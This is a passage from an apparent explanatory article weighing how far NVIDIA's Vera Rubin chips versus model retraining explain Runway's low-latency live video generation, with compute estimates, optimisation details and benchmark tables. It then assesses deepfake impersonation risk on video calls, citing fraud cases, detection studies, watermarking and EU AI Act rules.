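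GWM Worlds 2 followed on 3 September. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a world that a user steers with typed actions and camera movements while the model generates 720p video with sound at 24 frames per second. Runway first taught a clip generator to follow a script of timed events, then converted it into a streaming model with no fixed duration. Runway calls the original clip generator its foundational audio-video model and doesn't identify it as Gen-4.5.

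Alaluf and colleagues state that Solaris preserves the visual quality of its teacher, Gen-4.5, but their user study didn't compare the two. In nearly 7,500 comparisons, 250 participants judged Solaris against interfaces that the language model Claude Opus 5 had written in code. They preferred Solaris 62% of the time for following the instruction and 72% for natural behaviour. The researchers list legible text as one of the hardest remaining problems and say that coherence over long sessions needs further research. Nine months earlier, Runway had promised that GWM-1's characters could hold extended conversations "without quality degradation".

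## How much of the speed came from the hardware

Runway and NVIDIA both say that Gen-4.5 ran on Vera Rubin. The claims that the March demonstration used that port, and that its speed came from the new chips rather than from retraining, do not hold up. Readers of coverage that merges the port with the demonstration could mistakenly conclude that moving Gen-4.5 to Vera Rubin cut the wait for its first frame to under 100 milliseconds.

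### Why the March model was not the January port

Gen-4.5 had been available since December, but New Atlas and PetaPixel said the March model had not yet been named. Runway's write-up of the talk by NVIDIA's Richard Kerris likewise contrasts Gen-4.5 with "the new model".

Runway may well have made the new model from Gen-4.5, as it later did with Solaris. Even so, the new model would not be a port of Gen-4.5, because porting keeps a model's weights and retraining changes them. The speed would then have come from both the retraining and the chips.

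Neither Runway nor NVIDIA has published timings of the same video model on both Rubin and an older chip. Fortt's summary of the interview with Valenzuela does mention "meaningful" speed gains for the ported Gen-4.5, but that would be an oddly weak word for a 1,200-fold gain, from two minutes to 100 milliseconds.

### NVIDIA's case for the hardware

Kerris compares generative video to computer graphics, where a single film scene could once take weeks to render. He says that NVIDIA's RTX technology made real-time rendering possible eight years ago, and that Vera Rubin can now remove the same kind of wait from generative video.

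Retraining can cut the number of passes per chunk from 100 to four, and perhaps to one, but no further. After that, shortening the wait requires a smaller model, a lower resolution or more computing power. Faster chips therefore allow a larger model or a more detailed picture within the same time.

World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) estimates that an interactive 4K stream at 60 frames per second would require more than 100,000 tokens per second with ordinary video architectures. Remembering an hour of it would require a context of well over 100 million tokens. World Labs considers this neither feasible nor economically viable on today's infrastructure.

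Rubin's results on other kinds of models also support NVIDIA. Its 3.7-fold lead over the GB300 in NVIDIA's MLPerf results came under a strict time limit, which a live video model also faces. Early results may understate what Rubin can do. In April, NVIDIA reported that new software had raised the GB300's output on DeepSeek R1 from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens per second per GPU within six months. Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin to improve similarly.

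Software alone made the GB300 2.8 times as fast, so it is hard to credit a gain to a chip. A fair test would run the same model on both chips with equally mature software. Runway has come close to such a test, but with a different model and without Rubin.

### The work in one chunk of Runway Characters

*Runway Characters*, the company's November 2026 paper on its live conversation system, contains far more detail than Runway has given about the March model. The system's 57-billion-parameter model generates video in four-frame chunks and has 166.7 milliseconds for each one.

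Each chunk takes up 757 positions in the latent and needs four denoising passes. At two operations per weight and position, the matrix multiplications require roughly

57 billion weights × 2 operations × 757 positions × 4 passes ≈ 345 trillion operations

Runway counts 343 trillion operations per chunk, plus about 30 trillion for attention, for a total of about 373 trillion. At six chunks per second, the GPUs have to sustain 2.24 quadrillion operations per second, or 2.24 petaflops. An H100 peaks at 1.98 petaflops in FP8, so a single one could not keep up even running constantly at that peak.

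Two earlier texts give an effective 37 milliseconds per frame for Characters, an average that readers could easily mistake for a first-frame delay. One is a May engineering post (Runway, 2026), and the other is the abstract of a July paper listed on Runway's *Research Papers* page. The model produces four frames together, so it needs about 148 milliseconds before it has any of them, and it still has to decode them. The abstract also gives 1.75 seconds as the server's time from the end of the user's speech to the start of the character's response.

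### Why serving one user at a time is hard

Language model providers usually group many users' requests into a batch, so the GPU reads each weight from memory once for the whole batch. This saves a lot of time when reading the weights is the slow part. In Runway's system, a single user's chunk already uses each weight 757 times per pass, and the matrix multiplications run at about two-thirds of the H100's peak speed. Adding a second user to the batch would nearly double the time per chunk, and both users' pictures would freeze.

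*StreamWise* (Qiu, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Microsoft researchers, found the same with Alibaba's Wan 2.1. Processing four requests together made denoising less than 5% more efficient and slowed the decoder.

Runway therefore has to use several GPUs for one user's video. A pipeline like the one in *Wave Forcing* would raise the frame rate but delay every chunk. Runway ran the open-source system StreamDiffusionV2 as a pipeline on four H100s, with four passes, and estimated a delay of 3.2 seconds between a chunk's arrival and its finished frames.

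Runway chose tensor parallelism, which splits every large weight matrix among the GPUs so that they all work on the same chunk at once. Each pass takes less time, but the GPUs must add up their partial results in each of the model's 60 blocks. Each chunk takes four passes, so the GPUs exchange results 240 times.

A delay of a tenth of a millisecond in each of the 240 rounds would add up to 24 milliseconds, a seventh of the time available for the chunk. Runway's engineers once added a single check per chunk that made the CPU wait for the GPU, and the time per chunk rose from 168.5 to 278 milliseconds.

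### How Runway halved the number of H100s

Runway launched Characters on eight H100s per session, then moved it to four B200s, the newer Blackwell chips, still running the original software. After rewriting much of the software, Runway could serve a session from four H100s. The original software would have taken 240.9 milliseconds per chunk on four H100s, or only about 16 frames per second. The new software cut this to 159.3 milliseconds, and a later addition cut it to 147.4.

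The breakdown below comes from a separate profiling run and covers one of the GPUs that denoise, in milliseconds per chunk.

| Type of work | Original software | Optimised | With the combined kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications | 84.4 | 85.9 | 54.1 |
| Multiplication and exchange in one kernel | – | – | 40.9 |
| Upkeep of the cache | 69.7 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Exchange between GPUs | 28.6 | 21.2 | – |
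| Attention | 13.7 | 14.1 | 15.0 |
| Everything else | 42.9 | 26.5 | 22.6 |
| Total | 239.2 | 153.9 | 138.9 |

Most of the saving came from reducing work on the KV cache, the model's store of past frames. The cache holds the latest six chunks, one second of video, plus 1,246 slots that the system fills once per session. Only 757 of its 5,788 slots change with each chunk, but the original software reworked the whole cache in each of the 240 rounds. Runway made three changes so that the software does each piece of work once, when a new chunk enters the cache.

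The original software shifted the entire window of past chunks whenever a new one arrived. Runway switched to a ring buffer, in which each new chunk overwrites the oldest and the rest stay in place.

The model also encodes when and where in the video each key belongs. It does this by rotating the key's numbers through an angle that depends on its position, a method called rotary position embedding. The original software rotated all the cached keys again in every round, while the new version rotates each key once and stores the result. Position numbers can't grow forever, so every 42 chunks, or seven seconds, the system shifts them all back with one extra rotation. A chunk that includes this shift takes 263 milliseconds instead of 159, and a small buffer of finished video hides the delay.

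Finally, the original software converted the whole cache to the 8-bit FP8 format in every round. The new version converts only the incoming chunk. This requires a fixed scale for each part of the model, which the software sets from the first six chunks of the session, with a 50% margin for larger values.

Runway also removed some repeated calculations outside the cache. The four denoising passes use the same noise levels for every chunk, so the system can calculate once the adjustments that depend on those levels and then reuse them. This cut the time for one item from 11.8 to 0.8 milliseconds.

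The later addition changes how the GPUs combine their partial results. Originally, the GPUs finished a whole matrix multiplication before adding up these results. Runway's engineers wrote a kernel that does both at once. As soon as the GPUs finish one small tile of the result, the switch that connects them adds up their versions of it while they calculate the next tiles. One such operation takes 154 microseconds instead of 208.

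This kernel failed in production after passing its tests. It ran in August until the servers began to run out of memory after a software upgrade. The kernel reserved new memory for every prompt length, but the benchmarks did not reveal this because they always used the same prompt. Runway returned to the slower method, corrected the fault and switched the kernel on again on 8 October.

Two further measures save time without reducing the amount of computation. One of the four GPUs does the decoding, which takes 114 milliseconds, while the other three denoise the next chunk. The system also records its fixed sequence of kernels and replays it, a technique called CUDA graphs. Amplify Partners, an investor in Runway, says that starting thousands of small kernels one by one had noticeably slowed the model. Replay works only if the data stays at the same memory addresses, so Runway reserves the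 cache at its full size from the start.

Together, the changes made denoising 1.63 times as fast on the same chips with the same weights. Runway found no loss in lip-sync scores across 51 clips, and the scores differed no more than they did between repeated runs of the same software. It did not run a comparable test of general picture quality.

The changes did much less for the delay a user notices. In live conversations, the median time from the end of the user's speech to the character's voice was 2.13 seconds, of which the separate voice agent took 1.42. The combined kernel doesn't shorten this delay, because the system has to wait for the next slice of speech anyway. At the start of a session, the first frames left the system 5.4 to 9.9 seconds after a server took on the session, because the system has to process the reference picture and fill the cache with six slow initial chunks.

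Runway could have avoided such a start in the March demonstration only by preparing the model beforehand or using a very different system. If Runway had the model loaded and a session already running, "time to first frame" would mean the delay after a new prompt, not after opening the program.

### The same model on newer chips

Runway also ran the Characters model on B200s, so two generations of chips can be compared with the same weights. All the figures except the top one use the combined kernel.

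| GPUs | Milliseconds per chunk |
|---|---|
| 4 H100s, original software | 240.9 |
| 4 H100s | 147.4 |
| 8 H100s | 98.9 |
| 3 B200s | 142.9 |
| 4 B200s | 107.4 |
| 8 B200s | 65.5 |

With four GPUs, the newer chips were 1.37 times as fast. That is less than Runway gained by improving its software, and much less than the B200's 2.3-fold advantage in rated speed.

Part of the reason is that the B200 speeds up the arithmetic more than the exchanges between GPUs. Another is that Runway had tuned its software for the H100. Storing the cache in FP8 saves 17 milliseconds per chunk on H100s but adds 2.4 to 6.7 milliseconds on B200s, because Runway's B200 software has no attention kernel that can read the cache in that format. The one-day port of Gen-4.5 to Rubin could have had similar problems.

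Qiu and colleagues measured a similar gain with Wan 2.1. Compared with the older A100, four H100s were about 1.9 times as fast and four GB200s about 2.9 times, so the GB200 was about 1.5 times as fast as the H100, one generation earlier. They used 16-bit arithmetic and did not tune the software for Blackwell, which could have run faster with lower-precision arithmetic and tuned software. The H200, which has faster and larger memory, was only 5% faster than the H100. This fits the view that arithmetic speed, not memory speed, limits video models.

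Adding GPUs helps too, but with diminishing returns. When Runway doubled its H100s from four to eight, denoising became 1.49 times as fast, and the single decoder then limited the system to one chunk every 109 milliseconds. Qiu and colleagues needed 40 H200s to denoise video at playback speed with Wan 2.1, and those 40 were less than 18 times as fast as one. Their result shows that a company with enough hardware can reach real-time output without distillation, although a viewer would still have to wait for the whole clip.

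### An estimate for one Rubin GPU

Nobody has published a test of Runway Characters on Rubin, but the amount of work per chunk allows a rough estimate. The table divides 373 trillion operations by Rubin's rated speeds. Its last column assumes that Rubin reaches 32% of its peak, as the four H100s did.

| Number format on Rubin | Rated speed | Time per chunk at full speed | Time per chunk at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
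| NVFP4, advertised rate | 50 petaflops | 7.5 ms | 23 ms |
| NVFP4, without skipping zeros | 35 petaflops | 10.7 ms | 33 ms |
| FP8 | 17.5 petaflops | 21 ms | 67 ms |
| 16-bit | 4 petaflops | 93 ms | 292 ms |

If the model runs well in 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, a single Rubin GPU could denoise a chunk in well under 100 milliseconds, while four H100s take 147 milliseconds. This is the best argument that the hardware mattered, because the model is large and Runway has already retrained and carefully optimised it.

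The estimate leaves out decoding. The system can't decode the first chunk while denoising it, so the two times must be added. On H100s, denoising takes 147 milliseconds and decoding takes 114, for a total of 261, not far from the 292 that Runway measured between the arrival of a piece of audio and the finished frames. If Rubin decoded four times as fast as an H100, in line with its 16-bit rating, decoding would take about 29 milliseconds and the total in NVFP4 would be about 52, excluding network and display time.

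The 4-bit figures may be too optimistic. When Runway tried NVFP4 on two B200s, the model ran in real time at 141.4 milliseconds per chunk, but its pictures differed from the normal output by about 3 decibels more than repeated runs differ from each other, or roughly twice the squared error per pixel. Runway treats the result as an upper limit on speed, not a setting it would use for customers.

Rubin might also use a smaller share of its peak than the H100s did. Counted in the same way, the four B200s reached only about 19%. At that level, one Rubin GPU would take about 39 milliseconds per chunk at the advertised NVFP4 rate and about 112 in FP8. The FP8 time would miss the target even without decoding. But a single GPU doesn't spend time exchanging data with other GPUs, which could raise its share.

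The largest uncertainty is the March model. It may have had far fewer than 57 billion parameters, in which case the estimated time would fall roughly in proportion. If "HD" meant 1920 × 1080, the model would have to process about 2.7 times as many pixels as Characters, and the estimate would rise from 23 milliseconds to at least 63.

Without faster chips, Runway could have used more chips or reduced the work before the first frame. Eight B200s need 65.5 milliseconds per chunk, which leaves about 34 milliseconds for decoding and everything else. Reducing the work would be hard because Characters already generates the shortest possible chunk, a single latent frame. Runway would have to use fewer passes, a lower resolution or a smaller model, any of which could make the picture worse.

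### Real-time video on older chips

Several companies generate video in real time without Rubin. Reka's *Real-Time Video Generation* describes a model with 30 billion parameters that streams 720p video at 24 frames per second from one H100 server, while users change the scene with written instructions. The original model needed more than 100 passes for each segment. Reka reports that distillation made the whole process 11.8 times as fast, with no major loss of quality in a blind test with human judges. It also wrote its own inference software and used low-precision numbers to fit everything into the server's memory.

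NVIDIA deserves part of the credit for Reka's result, because Reka used FastGen, NVIDIA's software for distilling models, and worked closely with NVIDIA's engineers. NVIDIA can therefore contribute a great deal to a fast video model without supplying its newest chip. In the March demonstration, too, it may have contributed a great deal besides the chip.

RTFM, which World Labs built to run on a single H100 and presented in October 2025, lets a user move through a generated scene. It records the camera's position and direction for each frame and retrieves only frames from nearby places, which keeps the work per frame from growing. World Labs expects larger models with more computing power to do better.

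*Vidu S1* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs on several RTX 5090s, which are NVIDIA consumer graphics cards, instead of data-centre chips. Tsinghua University and Shengshu Technology developed it to animate characters that respond to spoken instructions. The model takes three denoising steps per frame. The researchers split each chunk of video among the GPUs and sped up the model with 8-bit arithmetic, combined kernels, and attention that skips less important connections.

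| System | Parameters | GPUs | Resolution | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Characters | 57 billion | 4 H100s | 704 × 1088 | 24 |
| Reka | 30 billion | One H100 server | 720p | 24 |
| RTFM | Not disclosed | 1 H100 | Not disclosed | "Interactive" |
| Vidu S1 | Not disclosed | Several RTX 5090s | 960 × 540 | Up to 42 |

These systems do different things, so the table can't show which is best. Reka doesn't say how many GPUs its server has, and Zhang and colleagues don't say how many they used. But the table shows that a company can stream video in real time, even with a very large model, on chips that NVIDIA introduced in 2022.

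None of the four systems has a published first-frame delay under 100 milliseconds. The nearest results at 1280 × 720 are 127 and 116 milliseconds, which Chou and colleagues reached on Blackwell chips. A chip 1.3 times as fast would bring both below 100. Rubin could plausibly be that much faster than Blackwell, so the new hardware may have made the difference between narrowly missing the target and meeting it.

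### What Rubin contributed and what it could not

A second estimate compares the effect of the chip with that of retraining. It assumes a model the size of Characters and a five-second video of 30 chunks. A clip generator that makes 100 passes over the whole video does the equivalent of 3,000 passes over one chunk before it can show anything. The retrained model can show its first chunk after four passes. The comparison favours the hardware because it uses Rubin's advertised NVFP4 rate but the H100's FP8 rate. It again assumes 32% of peak speed and leaves out decoding.

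| Model | Wait on one H100 | Wait on one Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Clip generator | About 7 minutes | About 17 seconds |
| Retrained streaming model | 0.59 seconds | 0.023 seconds |

Changing the chip shortens the wait about 25-fold, and retraining the model shortens it 750-fold. A single GPU gets below 100 milliseconds only with both changes. With several H100s or B200s, the retrained model comes much closer to the target, but no realistic number of Rubin GPUs would do the same for the clip generator. Even 72 of them working together without any loss would need about a quarter of a second, and in practice splitting the work causes large losses.

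Retraining was therefore necessary, both for the short wait and for letting the user change the prompt while the video runs. Rubin was not necessary for streaming or for 24 frames per second. To produce a first frame in under 100 milliseconds, a large model generating high-definition video needs more computing power than four H100s provide. Rubin is a convenient way to supply it, though eight B200s might have been enough. If the March model was small, it may not have needed even that much. Runway could find out by timing the same model, with the same prompt and number format, on a server with eight B200s.

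## Live generated video and impersonation

Two of the sites that covered the March demonstration warned that the technology would help impostors. PetaPixel imagined a scammer controlling an AI avatar that reacts to a real person. New Atlas expected fakes that start from real images, adapt to each viewer and might even respond to their body language.

The warning holds only if live generation lets a fake respond to its victim, such a fake deceives more people than a prepared clip or an existing live face swap, and criminals get hold of the technology.

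### Face swaps, talking avatars and prompted scenes

In a live face swap, software replaces a person's face in every frame of their camera feed, while the person still supplies the movements and the conversation. The open-source programs DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion do this on an ordinary computer. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) states that one public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough. A virtual camera, a program that appears as a webcam to the video-call software, then feeds the altered picture into the call.

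A speech-driven avatar doesn't require anyone on camera. Runway Characters animates a single picture to match speech, and a voice agent can generate the replies. Users can also clone a voice from a recording, share their webcam video with the character and add it to meetings on Zoom, Google Meet or Teams.

The March model generated a whole scene from typed prompts, so the demonstration advanced that kind of video generation rather than face swapping or conversation. A scammer who had to type a prompt for every gesture and expression would struggle to keep up a conversation with a victim.

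The warning fits Runway Characters much better, which Runway had released about a week before the demonstration. *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly* (McDowell, 2026), a post for Runway, explains the concern more precisely than either news site. An avatar can answer questions and overcome objections, which a prepared deepfake can't, so it makes a scammer posing as someone's grandchild far more convincing. McDowell added that few people would yet believe they were talking to a real person, but expected this to change very quickly.

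Runway currently trains its characters and its explorable worlds as separate models but is working towards a single base for both. An avatar that could also follow instructions about movement might turn its head when a suspicious victim asked it to. The March model could be a step towards such an avatar.

### Responding to the victim

The first premise is true, but it was true before March. A face swap responds to the victim because a person does the talking.

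Scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos recruit people they call "models" to make live video calls, aiming for about 100 a day from each, according to This Week in Fintech. Avatar software that took over this work could hold many more calls at once, so fraud could grow even if no single call became more convincing.

However, the software would also have to converse well enough to pass as human. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes a Turing test of systems that listen and answer in speech, none of which passed. They mostly understood what people said, but their tone, emotional expression and personality showed that they were machines. Runway Characters also takes about two seconds to start answering, although a scammer could blame the delay on a poor connection.

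### Fraud on video calls

In the best-known case, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee then sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers, Fortune (2024) reported. Police told reporters that everyone else on the call was fake and that the fraudsters had used video and audio from YouTube to create the likenesses, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). This account leaves unclear whether the fakes could answer questions.

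A Singapore businessman lost at least S$4.9 million after a Zoom call with a fake Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and other officials, according to the OECD's *Singapore Businessman Scammed via Deepfake Impersonation of Government Officials* (2026). Before the call, the fraudsters invited him by WhatsApp and email to a supposed government meeting about the Strait of Hormuz crisis and asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to Shin Min Daily News' *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026).

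Live fakes probably mattered more to a ring that Hong Kong police broke up in October 2024. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) reports that victims met a woman through a text that seemed to have been sent by mistake, and later saw her on video calls with an AI-generated face. Police estimated that the ring took more than $46 million. Keeping up an acquaintance over video calls would have been hard with prepared clips.

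The largest scheme, however, works mostly with unaltered recordings. North Korean hackers stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months, according to the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026). They take over someone's messaging account and invite that person's contacts to an imitation Zoom or Teams meeting, where they play secretly recorded webcam footage of the account's owner. They then claim the sound is faulty, switch to text messages and persuade the target to install a "fix", which is malware.

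The hackers have begun to use deepfakes of well-known people in the industry, but the FBI says they still rely overwhelmingly on real footage. This is strong evidence against the second premise, at least for short calls. A familiar face and a message from a friend's real account were enough, and the hackers faked a technical fault to hide that the footage couldn't respond. With a responsive avatar, they wouldn't need to fake a fault and might get through a longer conversation.

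No official total separates live video from other AI fraud. PPC Land reported that the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. That was about 4% of all losses reported to its internet crime centre. The count includes cloned voices and fake celebrity endorsements, and leaves out cases where the victim never realised AI was involved.

### How well people recognise fakes

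People recognise many deepfakes, but not reliably enough to protect a large payment. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were equally confident about both, so feeling certain gave them little protection.

People seem to spot fakes more easily in video than in still images. Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* reports that about 1,900 people who rated 70 short videos did better than the detection algorithms, although people had done no better than chance with still images.

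Newer avatars are harder to tell from real people. *Avatar V* (2026) reports that judges who saw a generated video of a person talking and the real recording side by side picked the real one 77.8% of the time. In 61.1% of cases, at least one of three judges chose the fake. That figure is high largely because it counts a mistake by any of the three. If each judge erred independently 22.2% of the time, at least one would be wrong in about 53% of cases. A victim on a call has a harder task because there is no real recording for comparison.

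All these studies used recordings. On a live call, the victim can ask a question or request a gesture, which should make a fake easier to expose. But the victim is also busy with the conversation and may already trust the caller from earlier messages. So the studies can't show whether a live avatar deceives more people than a clip or a face swap.

Fakes can also make people doubt genuine callers. Müller (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested 1,768 listeners. They were about as accurate on fake voices as listeners in a 2021 study (71.2% versus 72.9%), but less accurate on real voices (64.1% versus 72.7%).

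In experiments reported in *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026), 2,000 people saw speakers in simulated video calls, some telling the truth and some lying. Ordinary video filters or cartoon-like avatars altered how some speakers looked. Participants trusted the altered speakers less, especially when other speakers appeared unaltered, but they were no worse at telling lies from truth.

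### Automatic detectors on live calls

Firc and colleagues tested a detector on 108 live sessions, 36 of them genuine and 72 with a face swap. Six volunteers held still for two seconds and then followed random instructions, such as turning their head or covering their mouth. The researchers used AUC to measure how well the detector's scores separated fake sessions from genuine ones. AUC is the chance that a random fake gets a higher score than a random genuine session, so random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector would give 1.

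The AUC rose from 0.878 while people held still to 0.988 over all the gestures together. The gestures did not all help equally:

| What the caller does | AUC for DeepFaceLive | AUC for FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Holds still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changes expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turns or leans | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covers part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combines two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

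Asking callers to cover part of their face made FaceFusion harder to detect. This may be because the program has a setting that leaves hands and other objects in front of the face untouched, but Firc and colleagues did not test the program with that setting off. With only six volunteers, most of the other differences could be due to chance.

The complete system let 2.8% of the attacks through and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions. The false rejections would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one call in 1,000 were an attack, the system would reject about 114 genuine callers for every attacker it caught.

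The test covered only face swaps. An avatar driven by speech alone might fail when asked to cover its mouth, while a model that follows prompts might do so easily. Another detector for live calls tracks where people look during a two-person conversation. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports 82.5% accuracy against two real-time deepfake methods, which again leaves many errors.

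NVIDIA's Synthetic Video Detector, announced in July 2026, is instead a tool for checking video that others send to a newsroom, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia AI helps newsrooms detect fake videos*. NVIDIA reported an accuracy of up to 92% and a processing time of 22 milliseconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new Synthetic Video Detector can identify fake AI videos*.

If the 22 milliseconds apply to one frame, the detector could keep up with video at 24 frames per second, which allows about 42 milliseconds per frame. But NVIDIA's *synthetic-video-detector* (2026), the model's technical description, specifies uploaded MP4 files as input and reports no test on live calls. It also gives a lower accuracy, 85.64% on 4,000 videos, without separating missed fakes from false alarms. NVIDIA lists the same four video generators for training and testing, so accuracy could well be lower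 on videos from a new generator.

The detector is aimed at video from diffusion models, so it would suit a prompted scene like the one in March better than the face swaps criminals use now.

Calls also compress video heavily, which can hide the traces that detectors look for. In *Celeb-DF++* (2025), stronger compression lowered detectors' whole-video scores by an average of 7.5%. *NVIDIA's Deepfake Detector Hits 92% Accuracy*, from the minor site Live in the Future, puts the accuracy of NVIDIA's detector at 82% after compression, but the site is a weak source for this figure.

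### Does the hardware keep scammers out?

New Atlas noted that the demonstration ran on a Vera Rubin rack, so the technology was "not in the hands of the spammers and scammers yet", although hardware limits rarely last.

That was true of the March model, but the main obstacle was that Runway had not released it, so a criminal with a rack still couldn't have run it. The price of the hardware wouldn't stop a well-funded gang. At the $3.57 per GPU-hour that SemiAnalysis estimates, running all 72 GPUs costs the operator about $257 an hour. A rental company would charge more, but even ten times that is far less than the $25.6 million that Arup lost. In March nobody outside a small circle could rent such a rack, but by November several cloud companies had them.

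Scammers also don't need Rubin hardware. Firc and colleagues ran their face swaps on a single consumer graphics card. The weights of Alibaba's Wan 2.1, the starting point for several streaming models, are free to download, and Vidu S1 animates characters on several consumer cards. Runway Characters customers don't need a GPU, because Runway runs the model on its own servers. The third premise therefore holds for face swaps today and is plausible for avatars, regardless of Rubin's price.

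### Runway's rules, watermarks and labels

A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse customers. At launch, Runway banned characters that show children, barred characters from giving financial advice, and required authorisation for public figures and copyrighted characters. People can report the use of their likeness, and Runway says it monitors use and suspends offenders.

These rules would protect public figures more than private individuals. A filter can recognise a famous face, but it has no obvious way to determine whether the person in a customer's photo has consented. McDowell asks what checks Runway should require before someone copies a real person, but doesn't describe any. Moderation is also harder in a live conversation, because the user has already seen a harmful frame by the time anyone detects it.

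Companies can also mark their video as generated, for example by attaching information about its origin under the C2PA standard. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) point out in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that re-encoding or screen capture can strip this information, and a video call re-encodes everything. A strong enough watermark hidden in the pixels is more likely to survive, but the calling software has to look for it. Neither method helps against a criminal who runs an open model and leaves the mark out.

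Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to mark generated video in a machine-readable way. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on sale until February 2027 to meet the marking requirement.

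Such duties can make honest companies' avatars recognisable, but a fraudster has good reason to ignore them. A label also may not undo a video's effect. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* describes experiments in which people judged whether a man was guilty of a crime. Deepfakes could still influence viewers even after a warning.

Ho and colleagues argue that even a perfect detector would not necessarily prevent fraud, because the warning might come after the money is transferred or the victim might ignore it. They describe two attempts that failed for reasons unrelated to picture quality. Someone impersonating a Ferrari executive could not answer a question that relied on shared knowledge. In Japan, a suspected deepfake job applicant withdrew when the employer asked to meet in person.
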